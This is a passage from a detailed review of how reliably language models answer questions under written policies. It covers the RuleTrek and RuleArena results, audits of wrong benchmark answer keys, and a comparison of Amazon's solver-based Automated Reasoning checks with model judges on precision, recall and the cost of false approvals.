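| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% |
| Average | 69.4% | 40.2% |

The best of the six models was wrong about one time in eight. All six are models that an organization can download and run itself, and none is a leading model. The two weakest lower the average accuracy a lot. The leading models would presumably do better, but the test doesn't show by how much.

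In the last column, an answer has complete grounds only if the model's written reasoning covers every required condition, uses the right rules and evidence, and combines them correctly. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused it. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the loss wasn't covered. The first response is right by luck, and the same reasoning would give the wrong answer to a customer whose loss was covered.

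But the standard also fails answers that are merely brief. Suppose a customer wants to return a working, half-price lamp after 25 days. "No, because it was a sale item" settles the matter under the shop's refund policy, but it would count as incomplete because it doesn't mention the deadline. The 40% is therefore not a rate of faulty reasoning. Telling the models to cover every condition lowered it by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

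When models gave right answers with incomplete grounds, their most common failure was not basing a judgement on the rule that governs it. They also failed to combine the conditions properly more often than they failed to cite the evidence. This fits the earlier finding that models given clear instructions mostly make reasoning errors.

Model judges detected such gaps poorly. Among correct answers, the best of 18 existing evaluators distinguished complete grounds from incomplete ones with an AUROC of only 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model among them, scored 0.56.

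### Rules spread across many files

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is harder. It put models in a workspace with rule documents and case files, where they could search and run code. In a tax case, for example, the taxpayer's profile, salary records and royalty income might be in separate files. Eleven models each attempted the 240 tasks three times.

To score each answer, another model marks it 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, then multiplies this by a rating of the reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol's top score of 55.3 therefore means that it answered at least 55% of the tasks correctly, and probably more. The median model scored 46.3 and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 27.0.

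| Subject | Rules per task | Longest chain of rules | GPT-6.1 Sol | Median of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 3.7 | 85.9 | 71.9 |
| Games | 5.6 | 1.8 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 2.8 | 59.3 | 48.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 1.6 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 2.4 | 26.9 | 20.4 |
| PostgreSQL (a database system) | 13.9 | 4.1 | 25.5 | 15.0 |

Across all subjects, the average score fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with at least fourteen. It also fell from 62.3 to 26.4 as the chain of rules that depend on one another grew from at most one link to at least five. But the number of rules doesn't fully explain the scores, because tax has the highest scores and almost as many rules per task as PostgreSQL. Tax scores may be higher because tax forms set out their steps in order. Models have probably also seen a lot of tax guidance in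 training, which wouldn't help them with a company's private handbook.

Yuan and colleagues looked for the first decisive error in each of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures. In 54.9% of these failures, the model had the relevant evidence but chose the wrong set of rules. In cybersecurity tasks, models often found the general requirement but missed a control that applied only under certain conditions. In games, they merged separate rules for different travelling speeds. Other errors came from losing track of events. In one game, a protective spell was used up the first time it was triggered. GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for this, but Qwen3.8-Flash found the same rule and still treated the spell as active. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a voucher a customer has already used.

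When the researchers gave the models a verified list of the rules and their connections, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only from 55.3 to 60.4, and the other models' gains were also modest. The list should have fixed about half of the failures if choosing the wrong rules had been the only problem. Many tasks presumably contained a second difficulty that the first error had hidden, so better search alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

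RuleTrek probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary policy questions. GPT-6 Astra wrote the cases, and people revised any that were too simple. The eleven models tested include several small, cheap ones but no Claude model, and Astra was not tested. A question about the shop's refund policy usually needs one to three rules, so 76.5 is the more relevant score. Even that score is an average over strong and weak models, with deductions for imperfect reasoning.

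### Wrong answer keys

Some apparent model errors in such tests are errors in the tests themselves. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026), Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to cases. Their clearest count is from the tax part of RuleArena, where fixing one error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, or 9%. A line of the tax form says to subtract one number from another and enter 0 if the result is negative, but the program that produced the reference answers did not replace negative results with 0. In one case it entered −1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, while following the form gives a tax bill of $703.

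Xiao and Cai then rescored existing responses without changing them. The tax columns give the number of accepted answers, while scores on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, are percentages.

| Model | RuleArena tax (of 300) | LegalBench tax (of 96) | ConditionalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 | 58.6 → 58.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 | 52.3 → 47.9 |
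| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 | 58.0 → 47.2 |

About a third of Luna's apparent errors on RuleArena tax disappeared after correction. The change on LegalBench is much larger, but it came from a trivial bug in the scoring program, which deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. The corrected scores are a little generous, because the test accepts any amount within about 10% of the right one.

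ConditionalQA had the opposite problem, because its scoring program left a question out of the total if the model's output was missing. A model that often failed to produce usable output therefore lost no marks for it. Luna had 24 missing outputs and Gemma had 53. Other benchmarks gave credit for wrong answers. In one task, an agent had to tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether their budget covered it. Replies with the right total got full marks even when they were wrong about the budget.

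Xiao and Cai give no overall error rate for reference answers. They chose benchmarks that they could inspect and checked some of them only in part, so the 9% figure can't be applied to all reference answers. In another benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, they found identical cases with opposite labels. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same case will therefore mismatch the labels on at least 61 of the 11,545 test records, or about 0.5%. Xiao works for AWS, which sells a checking service, so the finding that unaided models do better on tax rules than reported is unlikely to be self-serving.

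The audit also affects results described above. RGDT-Bench takes its policy cases from ConditionalQA and its basketball cases from RuleArena, and Xiao and Cai found faults in both sources. One ConditionalQA question asks who can accompany an employee to a grievance meeting "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", but the reference answer lists those two people. It isn't known whether RGDT-Bench uses any of the faulty records. Nair and colleagues' tax results also come from RuleArena, but the correction changes too few answers to explain a score of 31%. In DeonticBench, some reference programs reached accepted answers through errors that cancelled out.

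### When people re-judge the labels

Labels that people assign by hand have problems too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, May 2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries that experts had marked as faithful to the article or not. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, and two people reviewed each case where the two models and the original label didn't all agree.

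In the smaller collection, 41 of 235 summaries were disputed, and the reviewers overturned 22 of the original labels. Measured against the new labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. In the larger collection, Gemini gained about 4 points and GPT about 2, but these figures are partly estimates because the reviewers read only the first 100 of 242 disputed cases. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other.

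These gains are probably overstated. Both reviewers were study authors, and they saw the models' explanations and the suspect passages before they decided. A fluent explanation can persuade people even when it's wrong. If the reviewers couldn't agree, a vote decided the outcome, and the two models had two of the five votes. Nobody re-examined the cases where both models had agreed with the original label, so any mistakes all three shared stayed in the data.

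Under the reviewers' labels, the models that judged the summaries did better than originally reported, but the systems that wrote the summaries did worse. The reviewers found more unsupported claims than the original experts had, and the share of summaries marked as unfaithful rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in the smaller collection.

### What follows for an organization's own rules

A single error rate is a poor guide to a model's reliability, because the rate can vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 34 on RuleTrek and got 87% of the corrected RuleArena tax cases right. In another experiment, Xiao and Cai gave Luna, Haiku 5.5 and Gemma the applicable rules and all the relevant facts for 69 bankruptcy cases, and asked for the smallest total value of property that would remain unprotected from creditors. All three models solved every case. When the prompt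 also included intermediate amounts from the original benchmark, many of which were too low, Haiku's score fell to 50. A chatbot might do similarly badly if its prompt contained both the current policy and an out-of-date summary of it.

A model with a perfect score on 69 cases could still have an error rate of up to about 4%. An error rate of a few percent or less seems a reasonable guess for today's leading models when the policy is short and clear and the customer supplies every relevant fact. RuleTrek suggests that error rates in the tens of percent are possible when the answer depends on a dozen connected rules in several files. These estimates are rough because none of the tests sampled real questions from customers or employees.

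An organization's overall error rate can't be determined from the published results, because it depends on what people ask. Most questions to a leave chatbot might be simple lookups, or they might come mainly from people whose circumstances are too unusual for the handbook to help. A company also has to handle customer questions that have more than one defensible answer or lack a necessary fact, whereas RuleTrek's makers revised any task with either problem.

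An organization could settle the matter for itself with a few hundred questions drawn at random from its own records:

1. Two people who know the policy answer each question from the document, without seeing the chatbot's answer. They can also mark a question as ambiguous or lacking a fact.
2. The complete system answers the same questions, including its search and its usual instructions. Answers that fail to arrive stay in the total.
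3. The reviewers count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They recheck every disagreement with their own answers and a random sample of the agreements, since their key may contain mistakes as well.

If the system makes no mistakes on 300 questions, its error rate is probably below 1%. If it makes ten mistakes on 500 questions, the rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. That range may be too wide to decide whether a check is worth its cost, in which case the organization would need to test more questions. It would also have to repeat the test when the model or the policy changed.

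It should also record what kind of question each mistake involved. If the chatbot is reliable on notice periods but often wrong about employees who have changed from part-time to full-time work, the employer could check only the answers about those employees and spare everyone else the delays.

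## Whether a solver catches more wrong answers than a second model

The most direct comparison of solvers and model judges on policy questions is in a paper from Amazon, in which Bayless and colleagues tested the company's own service, several model judges and several older systems on the same answers. The service approved far fewer wrong answers than any judge, but also far fewer right ones. A version of the service with recall close to a judge's was no more precise than that judge.

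### How the researchers made the wrong answers

The test uses ConditionalQA, the set of policy-document questions mentioned earlier, in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. Bayless and colleagues took 391 questions on 59 documents and treated the 377 human-written answers as correct. The other 14 questions can't be answered from their documents, so a checker shouldn't approve any answer to them. The researchers then made 172 more wrong answers by altering correct ones.

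The examples below use the leave policy. The employee has 14 months' service and hasn't mentioned notice, so the right answer is "Yes, if you give 8 weeks' notice".

| Type of wrong answer | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim reversed, condition kept | 112 | "No, if you give 8 weeks' notice" |
| Condition removed | 56 | "Yes" |
| Two contradictory answers merged | 4 | "Yes and no, if you give 8 weeks' notice" |
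| Question has no answer in the document | 14 | Any answer to "Is the leave paid?" |

Each system checked all 563 pairs three times, because language models can give different verdicts on the same pair. Each system therefore made 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on right answers and 558 on wrong ones. Nobody had vetted the policy models the service used.

### What each checker approved

The judges in the table used a prompt that Bayless and colleagues wrote for this test. The single judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5.

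| Checker | Right answers approved | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges, all approve | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
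| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MiniCheck | 954 | 195 | 88.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |
| Approves everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% |

Bayless and colleagues aimed for a soundness rate of at least 99%, and only their service and LINC reached it. LINC failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, so it isn't a practical alternative.

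The service made 10 false approvals and the best judge made 49, but their error rates among approved answers were closer, at 5.6% and 7.3%. Most of the difference in soundness comes from the service approving far fewer answers. If an operator randomly deferred 73% of the 671 answers that the thinking judge approved, about 169 right answers and 13 wrong ones would remain, for a soundness rate of 99.2%. That would meet the 99% target at the same recall as the service, with about three more false approvals.

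The closest to a fair comparison in the table is between the service with one translation and the three judges that all had to approve an answer. The judges have slightly higher recall and precision. The thinking judge did better than both, approving nearly twice as many right answers as the service with one translation at about the same precision.

Using a solver doesn't guarantee good precision either. Two other systems that translate text into logic, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought, had precision of 86.4% and 81.2%, both lower than that of any judge in the table.

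The judges' decisions depended heavily on the prompt. They had to look for conditions and edge cases that the answer failed to mention, then choose one of the seven results that Amazon's service can return, and only "valid" counted as approval. With a simple prompt from the FACTS Grounding benchmark, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved 87.6% of the right answers and 274 of the wrong ones. An operator can therefore make a judge much stricter by rewording its instructions, and the test didn't include a search for the best wording at any given recall.

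The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a judge without extended thinking had to give its verdict before writing out any reasoning. This may explain why extended thinking raised recall so much. The test did not include a group of three judges with extended thinking, which would have been the natural comparison for a service that uses three translations.

Requiring all three judges to approve an answer, instead of a majority, only reduced the number of wrong answers passed from 35 to 30. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the number would have fallen to about 2. As described earlier, the judges often make the same mistakes, and so do the translations. Requiring all three translations to agree, instead of two, reduced the service's false approvals from 14 to 10, but independent mistakes would have reduced them to less than one.

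### How costly a false approval has to be

The service approved 492 fewer answers than the thinking judge and made 39 fewer false approvals. If all deferrals are equally harmful, the service is the better choice when a false approval is more than about 13 times as harmful as a deferral.

But if a false approval costs more than about 18 deferrals, sending every answer to a person costs less than using the service. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrong, so it avoided about 18 deferrals for each false approval. The table shows the total cost of all 1,689 decisions, with one deferral as the unit.

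| Checker | False approval costs 5 | False approval costs 15 | False approval costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,185 | 2,365 | 4,135 |
| One judge with extended thinking | 1,263 | 1,753 | 2,488 |
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 1,560 | 1,660 | 1,810 |
| LINC | 1,618 | 1,628 | 1,643 |
| Approves nothing | 1,689 | 1,689 | 1,689 |

The service costs less than both the judge and a fully manual process only when a false approval costs about 13 to 18 times as much as a manual review. LINC costs even less in that range, but it made only one false approval, too few to estimate its error rate. The service's narrow range weakens the argument that solvers suit high-stakes questions, because a company that can't tolerate false approvals shouldn't accept an error in one out of 18 approved answers.

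The range depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the test were wrong, far more than one would expect from a good chatbot with a short, clear policy. If only 2% were wrong and each checker passed the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the test, about 0.24% of the service's approvals would be wrong, compared with 0.32% of the judge's. The service would then be the best of the three options if a false approval did between about 280 and 410 times as much harm as a deferral. Few wrong answers do that much harm, though one that made somebody miss a deadline for a disability benefit might.

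### Giving the judge the extracted rules

Unlike a judge, Amazon's service works from a list of extracted rules and applies them with a solver. Bayless and colleagues partly separated the effects of these two differences by giving the rules to the three judges, with or without the original document. This test covers 1,566 decisions instead of 1,689, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

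| What the three judges read | Right answers approved (of 1,047) | False approvals (of 519) | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| Extracted rules | 259 | 18 | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| Both | 358 | 37 | 97.6% | 90.6% | 34.2% |

With only the rules and no solver, the judges nearly reached the 99% target. They did about as well as the service with one translation, which uses a solver to apply the same kind of rules and had a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 28.0%. So the solver doesn't seem to have added much accuracy here. The rest of the service's advantage came from approving an answer only when three translations agreed, which also cut its recall almost in half.

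It isn't clear why the rules made the judges stricter. A list of rules leaves out much of the document, so a judge may find less support for any answer, right or wrong. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain part of them.

### Amazon's "up to 99%"

AWS announced the service's general release in August 2025, three months before Bayless and colleagues first posted their paper. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". An AWS blog post about the release described the figure as "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) repeated the first wording that November. AWS does not explain in any of the three what the 99% measures or which data it comes from.

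The paper's results for the default setting, where three translations must agree, show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Soundness rate | 99.4% |
| Share of wrong answers not approved | 98.2% |
| Precision | 94.4% |
| Accuracy (share of all answers sorted correctly) | 42.4% |
| Recall | 14.9% |

In this test the service recognized about one in seven correct responses, though a customer who reads "accuracy at detecting correct responses" might reasonably expect it to recognize most of them. The 99% could refer to soundness, or to a different measure on a different test, perhaps with a vetted policy model. Because AWS says "up to" 99%, the figure could also be its best result.

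Bayless and colleagues defend their use of soundness on the grounds that their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a false approval. They accept that soundness rewards a system for declining, so they also report recall. Soundness measures that likelihood, although, as noted earlier, it also rises when the chatbot improves. Precision is more useful to a customer or clerk deciding whether to trust an approved answer.

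### How far to trust the comparison

Bayless and colleagues were testing their employer's product, and they chose the data, the judges' prompt and the main measure. They haven't released the altered answers, so nobody else can rerun the test. To their credit, they published the counts that most of the criticisms above rely on.

The wrong answers may also differ from those of a real chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. Three in five of them reverse the claim. Real chatbots also quote outdated terms, add promises and apply the wrong rule, and a checker that catches reversed claims may still miss these other errors. The results don't show which types of wrong answer each checker missed. Xiao and Cai's audit found at least one faulty reference answer in ConditionalQA, so some of the answers that were labelled right but rejected by strict checkers may have been wrong.

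Each pair appears three times, so the 1,689 decisions give less precise results than the same number of independent decisions would. The service's 10 false approvals could come from as few as four different answers. Even if every decision had been independent, the true share of wrong answers among the service's approvals could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, and the thinking judge's 7.3% is well inside that range.

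Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. Today's leading models should be both better judges and better translators, so the age of the models could favour either side. The service was also at a disadvantage because its policy models were unvetted. In the small Ryanair study described earlier, vetting nearly doubled recall, and a similar gain on ConditionalQA would change the comparison considerably.

Nobody outside AWS seems to have published a benchmark of the service as of early December 2026. The closest is *The cure?*, an informal trial from September 2025 in which the consultancy tecRacer invented an insurer that covers damage by zombies, vampires and aliens. On the first few questions, the service's verdicts looked right when it gave any, but one changed between runs. For a client with 51 zombies, when the limit is 50, the service first rated "not covered" as Valid and later called the same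 text ambiguous. A few questions can't show how often the service is wrong, but they do confirm that whether it defers depends partly on chance.

Solvers did better in the experiment by Wang and colleagues on non-disclosure agreements, described earlier. The solver cut false approvals with all five models, but the labels in that test favoured it.

### Near-perfect precision on logic puzzles

Solver-based checks have done much better on puzzles. Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, test each translated rule with concrete examples:

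1. A language model translates the puzzle into a program, and a solver works out the answer.
2. For each rule in the puzzle, the model also writes one example that obeys the rule and one that breaks it.
3. The solver tests whether the program allows the first example and excludes the second.
4. If every rule passes, the system marks its answer as verified. Otherwise it tries to repair the program or writes a new one.

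In one puzzle, Stacy can't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty program banned only some shared types, so it still allowed both to repair televisions. An example in which they both do so exposed the error.

The table shows the results with GPT-4. The researchers found that some of the benchmarks' reference answers were wrong, so the table gives precision before and after they corrected those answers. The last column is GPT-4's accuracy on all the questions when it reasoned in writing without a solver.

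| Benchmark | Questions | Share verified | Precision, original key | Precision, corrected key | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission tests) | 230 | 21.7% | 94.0% | 100% | 35.1% |
| FOLIO | 204 | 25.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 70.6% |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 43.7% | 100% | 100% | 75.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 66.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 75.2% | 98.7% | 100% | 68.1% |

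The solver-based check verified roughly 1,000 answers without a mistake, which is impressive for a model as old as GPT-4. The AR-LSAT result is the most striking because the model was usually wrong on its own, but only about 50 answers were verified there, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. On PrOntoQA, a user who accepted every answer from GPT-4 alone would have been wrong only 1.2% of the time, while the solver-based check left a third of the answers unverified.

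With the weaker GPT-3.5, the system verified no answers on two benchmarks and at most 16% on the others, though its precision still averaged 97%. Five wrong answers passed verification. In one, the program treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example involved someone who was one but not the other. In another, the model turned "Fiona is quiet" into its opposite in both the program and the example, so the two agreed.

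Raza and Milic-Frayling didn't compare their check with a model judge, so their results don't show that a solver is the better checker. The puzzles are also much clearer than policies, because they state every rule in a few lines and have one intended reading. That may explain much of the gap between their 100% and the 94.4% in Amazon's test.

Their idea might still help with policy models, because Amazon's three translations cover only the question and answer. Suppose a policy model wrongly requires 6 weeks' notice for leave instead of 8. Examples with 10 weeks' notice and 2 weeks' notice would both pass. Only an example with 6 or 7 weeks would reveal the error, so the examples need to be close to each limit.

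### Judges under a strict error limit

When a judge gives a score rather than just a verdict, its operator can make it as strict as they want by approving only answers that score above a chosen cutoff. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges do when the cutoff is strict.

Their limit applies to the opposite mistake from the one Amazon limits. In their study, a "false positive" is a faithful answer that the judge flags as a hallucination, which amounts to a needless deferral. They asked how many hallucinated answers a judge can catch if it flags at most 1% of faithful ones.

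An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing caught 82.9% of hallucinated answers at its normal setting, but also flagged 17.3% of faithful ones. When it was limited to flagging 5% of faithful answers, it caught 60.5% of hallucinated ones, and at a 1% limit it caught only 35.4%. The catch rate at the 1% limit ranged from 57.4% on questions about Covid research to 5.0% on FinanceBench and 3.0% on DROP, a reading test that often needs arithmetic. The judge may also miss many wrong answers to policy questions that need a calculation.

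Reasoning usually made judges more accurate overall but worse at the strict limit. In the clearest case, from the related task of detecting unsafe text, one model caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning. As a judge writes out its reasoning, its confidence tends to rise even when it is wrong, and a strict cutoff can't remove mistakes that score as high as correct verdicts. In one example, the probability a judge gave that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%.

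One exception was the Covid questions, where the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the two scores raised the catch rate to 79.2%. Scores taken from the probabilities of the words "pass" and "fail" worked much better than asking the judge to state its confidence from 0 to 100. On several of the safety datasets, stated confidence caught nothing at the 1% limit.

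An organization that fears false approvals needs the reverse figure, the share of right answers a judge can approve while passing at most 1% of wrong ones. Chegini and colleagues don't report it. Overconfident mistakes would presumably cause the same problem here, so raising a judge's cutoff may not be enough to match the service's low false-approval rate. The judges in the study are also small or old. Still, the study shows what Amazon's test is missing, since the judges in that test gave only a category and had no cutoff to adjust.

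### Comparisons in neighbouring fields

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) made the kind of comparison that Amazon's paper lacks, though for simulators written by language models. It took the answers each judge was most confident in, up to the number accepted by Vouch, a program-based check. On the same 2,028 cases, a judge based on Claude Haiku accepted 1.1% wrong answers, against 0.2% for Vouch. Two other Haiku judges also did significantly worse than Vouch. But which method does better can evidently depend on the judge. One based on the stronger Claude Sonnet, using its own verdicts, accepted 94.1% of the cases it saw without a single wrong answer, while Vouch accepted 84.2%.

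*PROBE* (2026), which covers agents that use tools under written policies, found that a judge flagged many compliant cases and missed a few violations. Two of the researchers labelled 207 cases by hand and found violations in 20% of them, while the judge reported violations in 77%. The judge passed 48 cases, 4 of which were violations. In the terms used here, its recall was 27% and its precision 92%, close to the three judges in Amazon's test. The researchers had given the four policies in this comparison to a judge instead of a program, so these policies may be harder than average.

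Programs sometimes judge more accurately than models because they have better information. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-written programs agreed with people on whether an agent had completed a computer task in 113 of 120 cases, and a model judge agreed in 95. The programs could inspect the application's data directly, while the judge worked from screenshots and a log. A refund checker that reads the delivery date from the order record has the same advantage over a judge that is given only the conversation, whether or not the checker uses a solver.

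### A test that would settle it

A better test would start with answers that current chatbots gave to real customers or employees, graded by people who know the policy. Because good chatbots make few mistakes, researchers would need to collect many answers, or look for mistakes among harder questions and adjust the totals to account for that focus.

The solver-based check and the judge should use the same language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses the same model for a solver-based check and three kinds of judge, and also optimizes two of the judges' prompts. Both methods should also get the same human help. If reviewers spend several hours correcting the policy model, the judge should receive their clarifications too, such as whether passengers who flew anyway can claim a refund for a delay.

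The researchers would then set the judge's cutoff on separate questions, so that it approves the same share of right answers as the solver, and count the false approvals. They should treat repeated runs and questions about the same document as related, and publish the data. It would also be worth testing a rule that approves an answer only if both the solver and the judge do. If the two make different mistakes, this rule could work better than either one alone, though it would lower recall further.

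Such a test would need over 3,000 approved answers from each checker to reliably detect a difference as small as 5.6% against 7.3%. About 600 from each would be enough to detect whether a solver halves the judge's rate. If even that larger effect didn't show up, most organizations would have little reason to build a policy model just to catch more errors.

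## Whether the user ends up with a better answer

After a checker blocks a wrong answer, the customer still needs to know whether the lamp can be returned. The software can rewrite the answer and check it again, or pass the question to a clerk. The customer benefits only if one of these steps produces a correct answer in time to be useful.

### Rewriting rejected answers

Bayless and colleagues tested automatic rewriting in two experiments. The first used vetted models of six businesses' customer-facing policies. Amazon's service checked a language model's answers to questions about these policies. Whenever the verdict wasn't Valid, a model received the service's findings and rewrote the answer. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

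How well this worked depended on the first verdict.

| Verdict on the first answer | Became Valid within five rounds | Average rounds, if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.4 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.5 |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% | 2.3 |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% | 1.7 |
| Impossible | 0% | – |

Most of the overall gain came from Satisfiable answers, because the two scenarios the service returns with this verdict often show which condition is missing. If "yes, you can take leave" is true with 10 weeks' notice and false with 3, the language model can add "if you give 8 weeks' notice". Ambiguous and untranslated answers were harder to fix because the fault was often in the policy model, which might lack a variable or have two that overlap, and rewriting the answer can't correct that. The paper doesn't give the number of answers in each row, so 83.3% might be as few as five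 out of six.

A smaller experiment suggests that scenarios like these are the useful part of the feedback. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used 65 questions about a machine's written safety requirements. With no feedback, 55.4% of the final answers were right, and asking the model to repair its own answer raised this only to 58.5%. Listing the violated requirements raised it to 80.0%, and adding a concrete counterexample raised it to 98.5%. The solver that supplied the feedback also scored the answers, though people had checked that each question had an answer a solver could verify.

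Bayless and colleagues' second experiment used the altered ConditionalQA answers from their detection test, and the gain was much smaller than in the first experiment. The share of Valid answers rose from 10.5% (55 answers) to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% (123 answers) after ten. The detection test used unvetted policy models. If this experiment used the same ones, that may explain much of the difference from the first.

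In both experiments, the checker that guided the rewriting also measured the improvement. An answer can become Valid without becoming more useful. For example, "You can take leave if you meet the conditions for leave" follows from any leave policy but doesn't help the employee.

Many of the rewritten answers were also already right before rewriting. In the detection test, about 64% of the answers that the service didn't approve were right. Yet in the rewriting prompt, Bayless and colleagues told the model it would get "an explanation of why the original answer is incorrect". Some of the rise in Valid answers must therefore come from rewording right answers until the service accepted them, and a model that believes a right answer is wrong may also make it worse. The researchers didn't have people grade the rewritten answers, so we can't tell how often either happened.

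### What other judges thought of the rewritten answers

Other checkers did judge the results. In the ConditionalQA experiment, each of five checkers guided its own series of rewrites for up to ten rounds. The two middle columns below show the share of each checker's finally approved answers that a panel of three model judges rejected, and the share that a single judge with a prompt from the FACTS Grounding benchmark rejected. Both are calculated from the published soundness scores.

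| Checker guiding the rewrites | Approved, before → after | Approvals the panel rejected | Approvals the FACTS judge rejected | Unanswerable questions approved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | 10.5% → 23.6% | 43% | 26% | 1 |
| Panel of three judges | 23.8% → 77.6% | – | 11% | 9 |
| FACTS judge | 38.7% → 100% | 46% | – | 14 |
| FACTS judge, second prompt | 53.6% → 99.6% | 54% | 22% | 14 |
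| Single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.0% → 99.8% | 44% | 19% | 14 |

Bayless and colleagues point out that their service had the highest soundness rate according to every outside judge, at 89.9% and 93.9%, but this is mostly because it approved so few answers. The panel rejected about as many of the answers the service approved as of those the single judge approved, and the FACTS judge rejected more of the service's.

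A rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong, because the panel approved only about a third of the correct answers in the detection test. The model judges may also agree with one another partly because they are similar models. After answers were rewritten with guidance from the FACTS and single judges, the service rated only about 10% of them Valid, roughly the same share as before any rewriting. Each checker seems mainly to have improved the answers by its own standard.

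The last column is the best evidence for the service, because people had decided in advance that the documents didn't answer these 14 questions. The service approved only one answer, while three of the model judges approved all 14. Some of those approvals may be harmless, since approving a rewritten answer such as "the policy doesn't say" counts as an error here even though the answer is correct. Even so, an operator who has answers rewritten until a single model judge approves them should expect it to approve almost all of them.

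### Formal rules for financial questions

A company can also avoid the need for rewriting by giving the model the formal rules before it answers. In *VERAFI*, two AWS researchers tested this on questions about the financial filings of four American companies. They used Amazon's service to write more than 80 rules, such as the formula for return on assets, and put them in the model's prompt.

| System | Factually correct |
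|---|---|
| Retrieval by embeddings | 33.3% |
| With a second model reordering the passages | 52.4% |
| With a calculator, Python and web search as well | 90.4% |
| With the formal rules in the prompt as well | 94.7% |

The abstract emphasizes the rise from 52.4% to 94.7%. The tools account for 38 points of that rise and the rules for 4.3. The test probably had only 21 questions, because the share of questions for which each search method found a relevant passage is a multiple of 1/21. If so, 4.3 points is about one question. The two prompts also differed in ways other than the rules, and a model graded the answers.

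No solver checked the answers, and the rules were only advice that the model could ignore, so the result provides little evidence about formal checking. It does suggest that a company whose chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes should give it a calculator before buying a formal checker.

### Customer-service agents

Researchers have more evidence about agents that change records as well as answer questions. They often test these agents on τ²-bench. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the earlier τ-bench. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, and in others it should make a change after taking the required steps, such as getting the customer's confirmation. In the telecom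 tasks the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the work.

An agent that handles a request properly only some of the time isn't much use to a company, so many researchers report pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, its score for that task is

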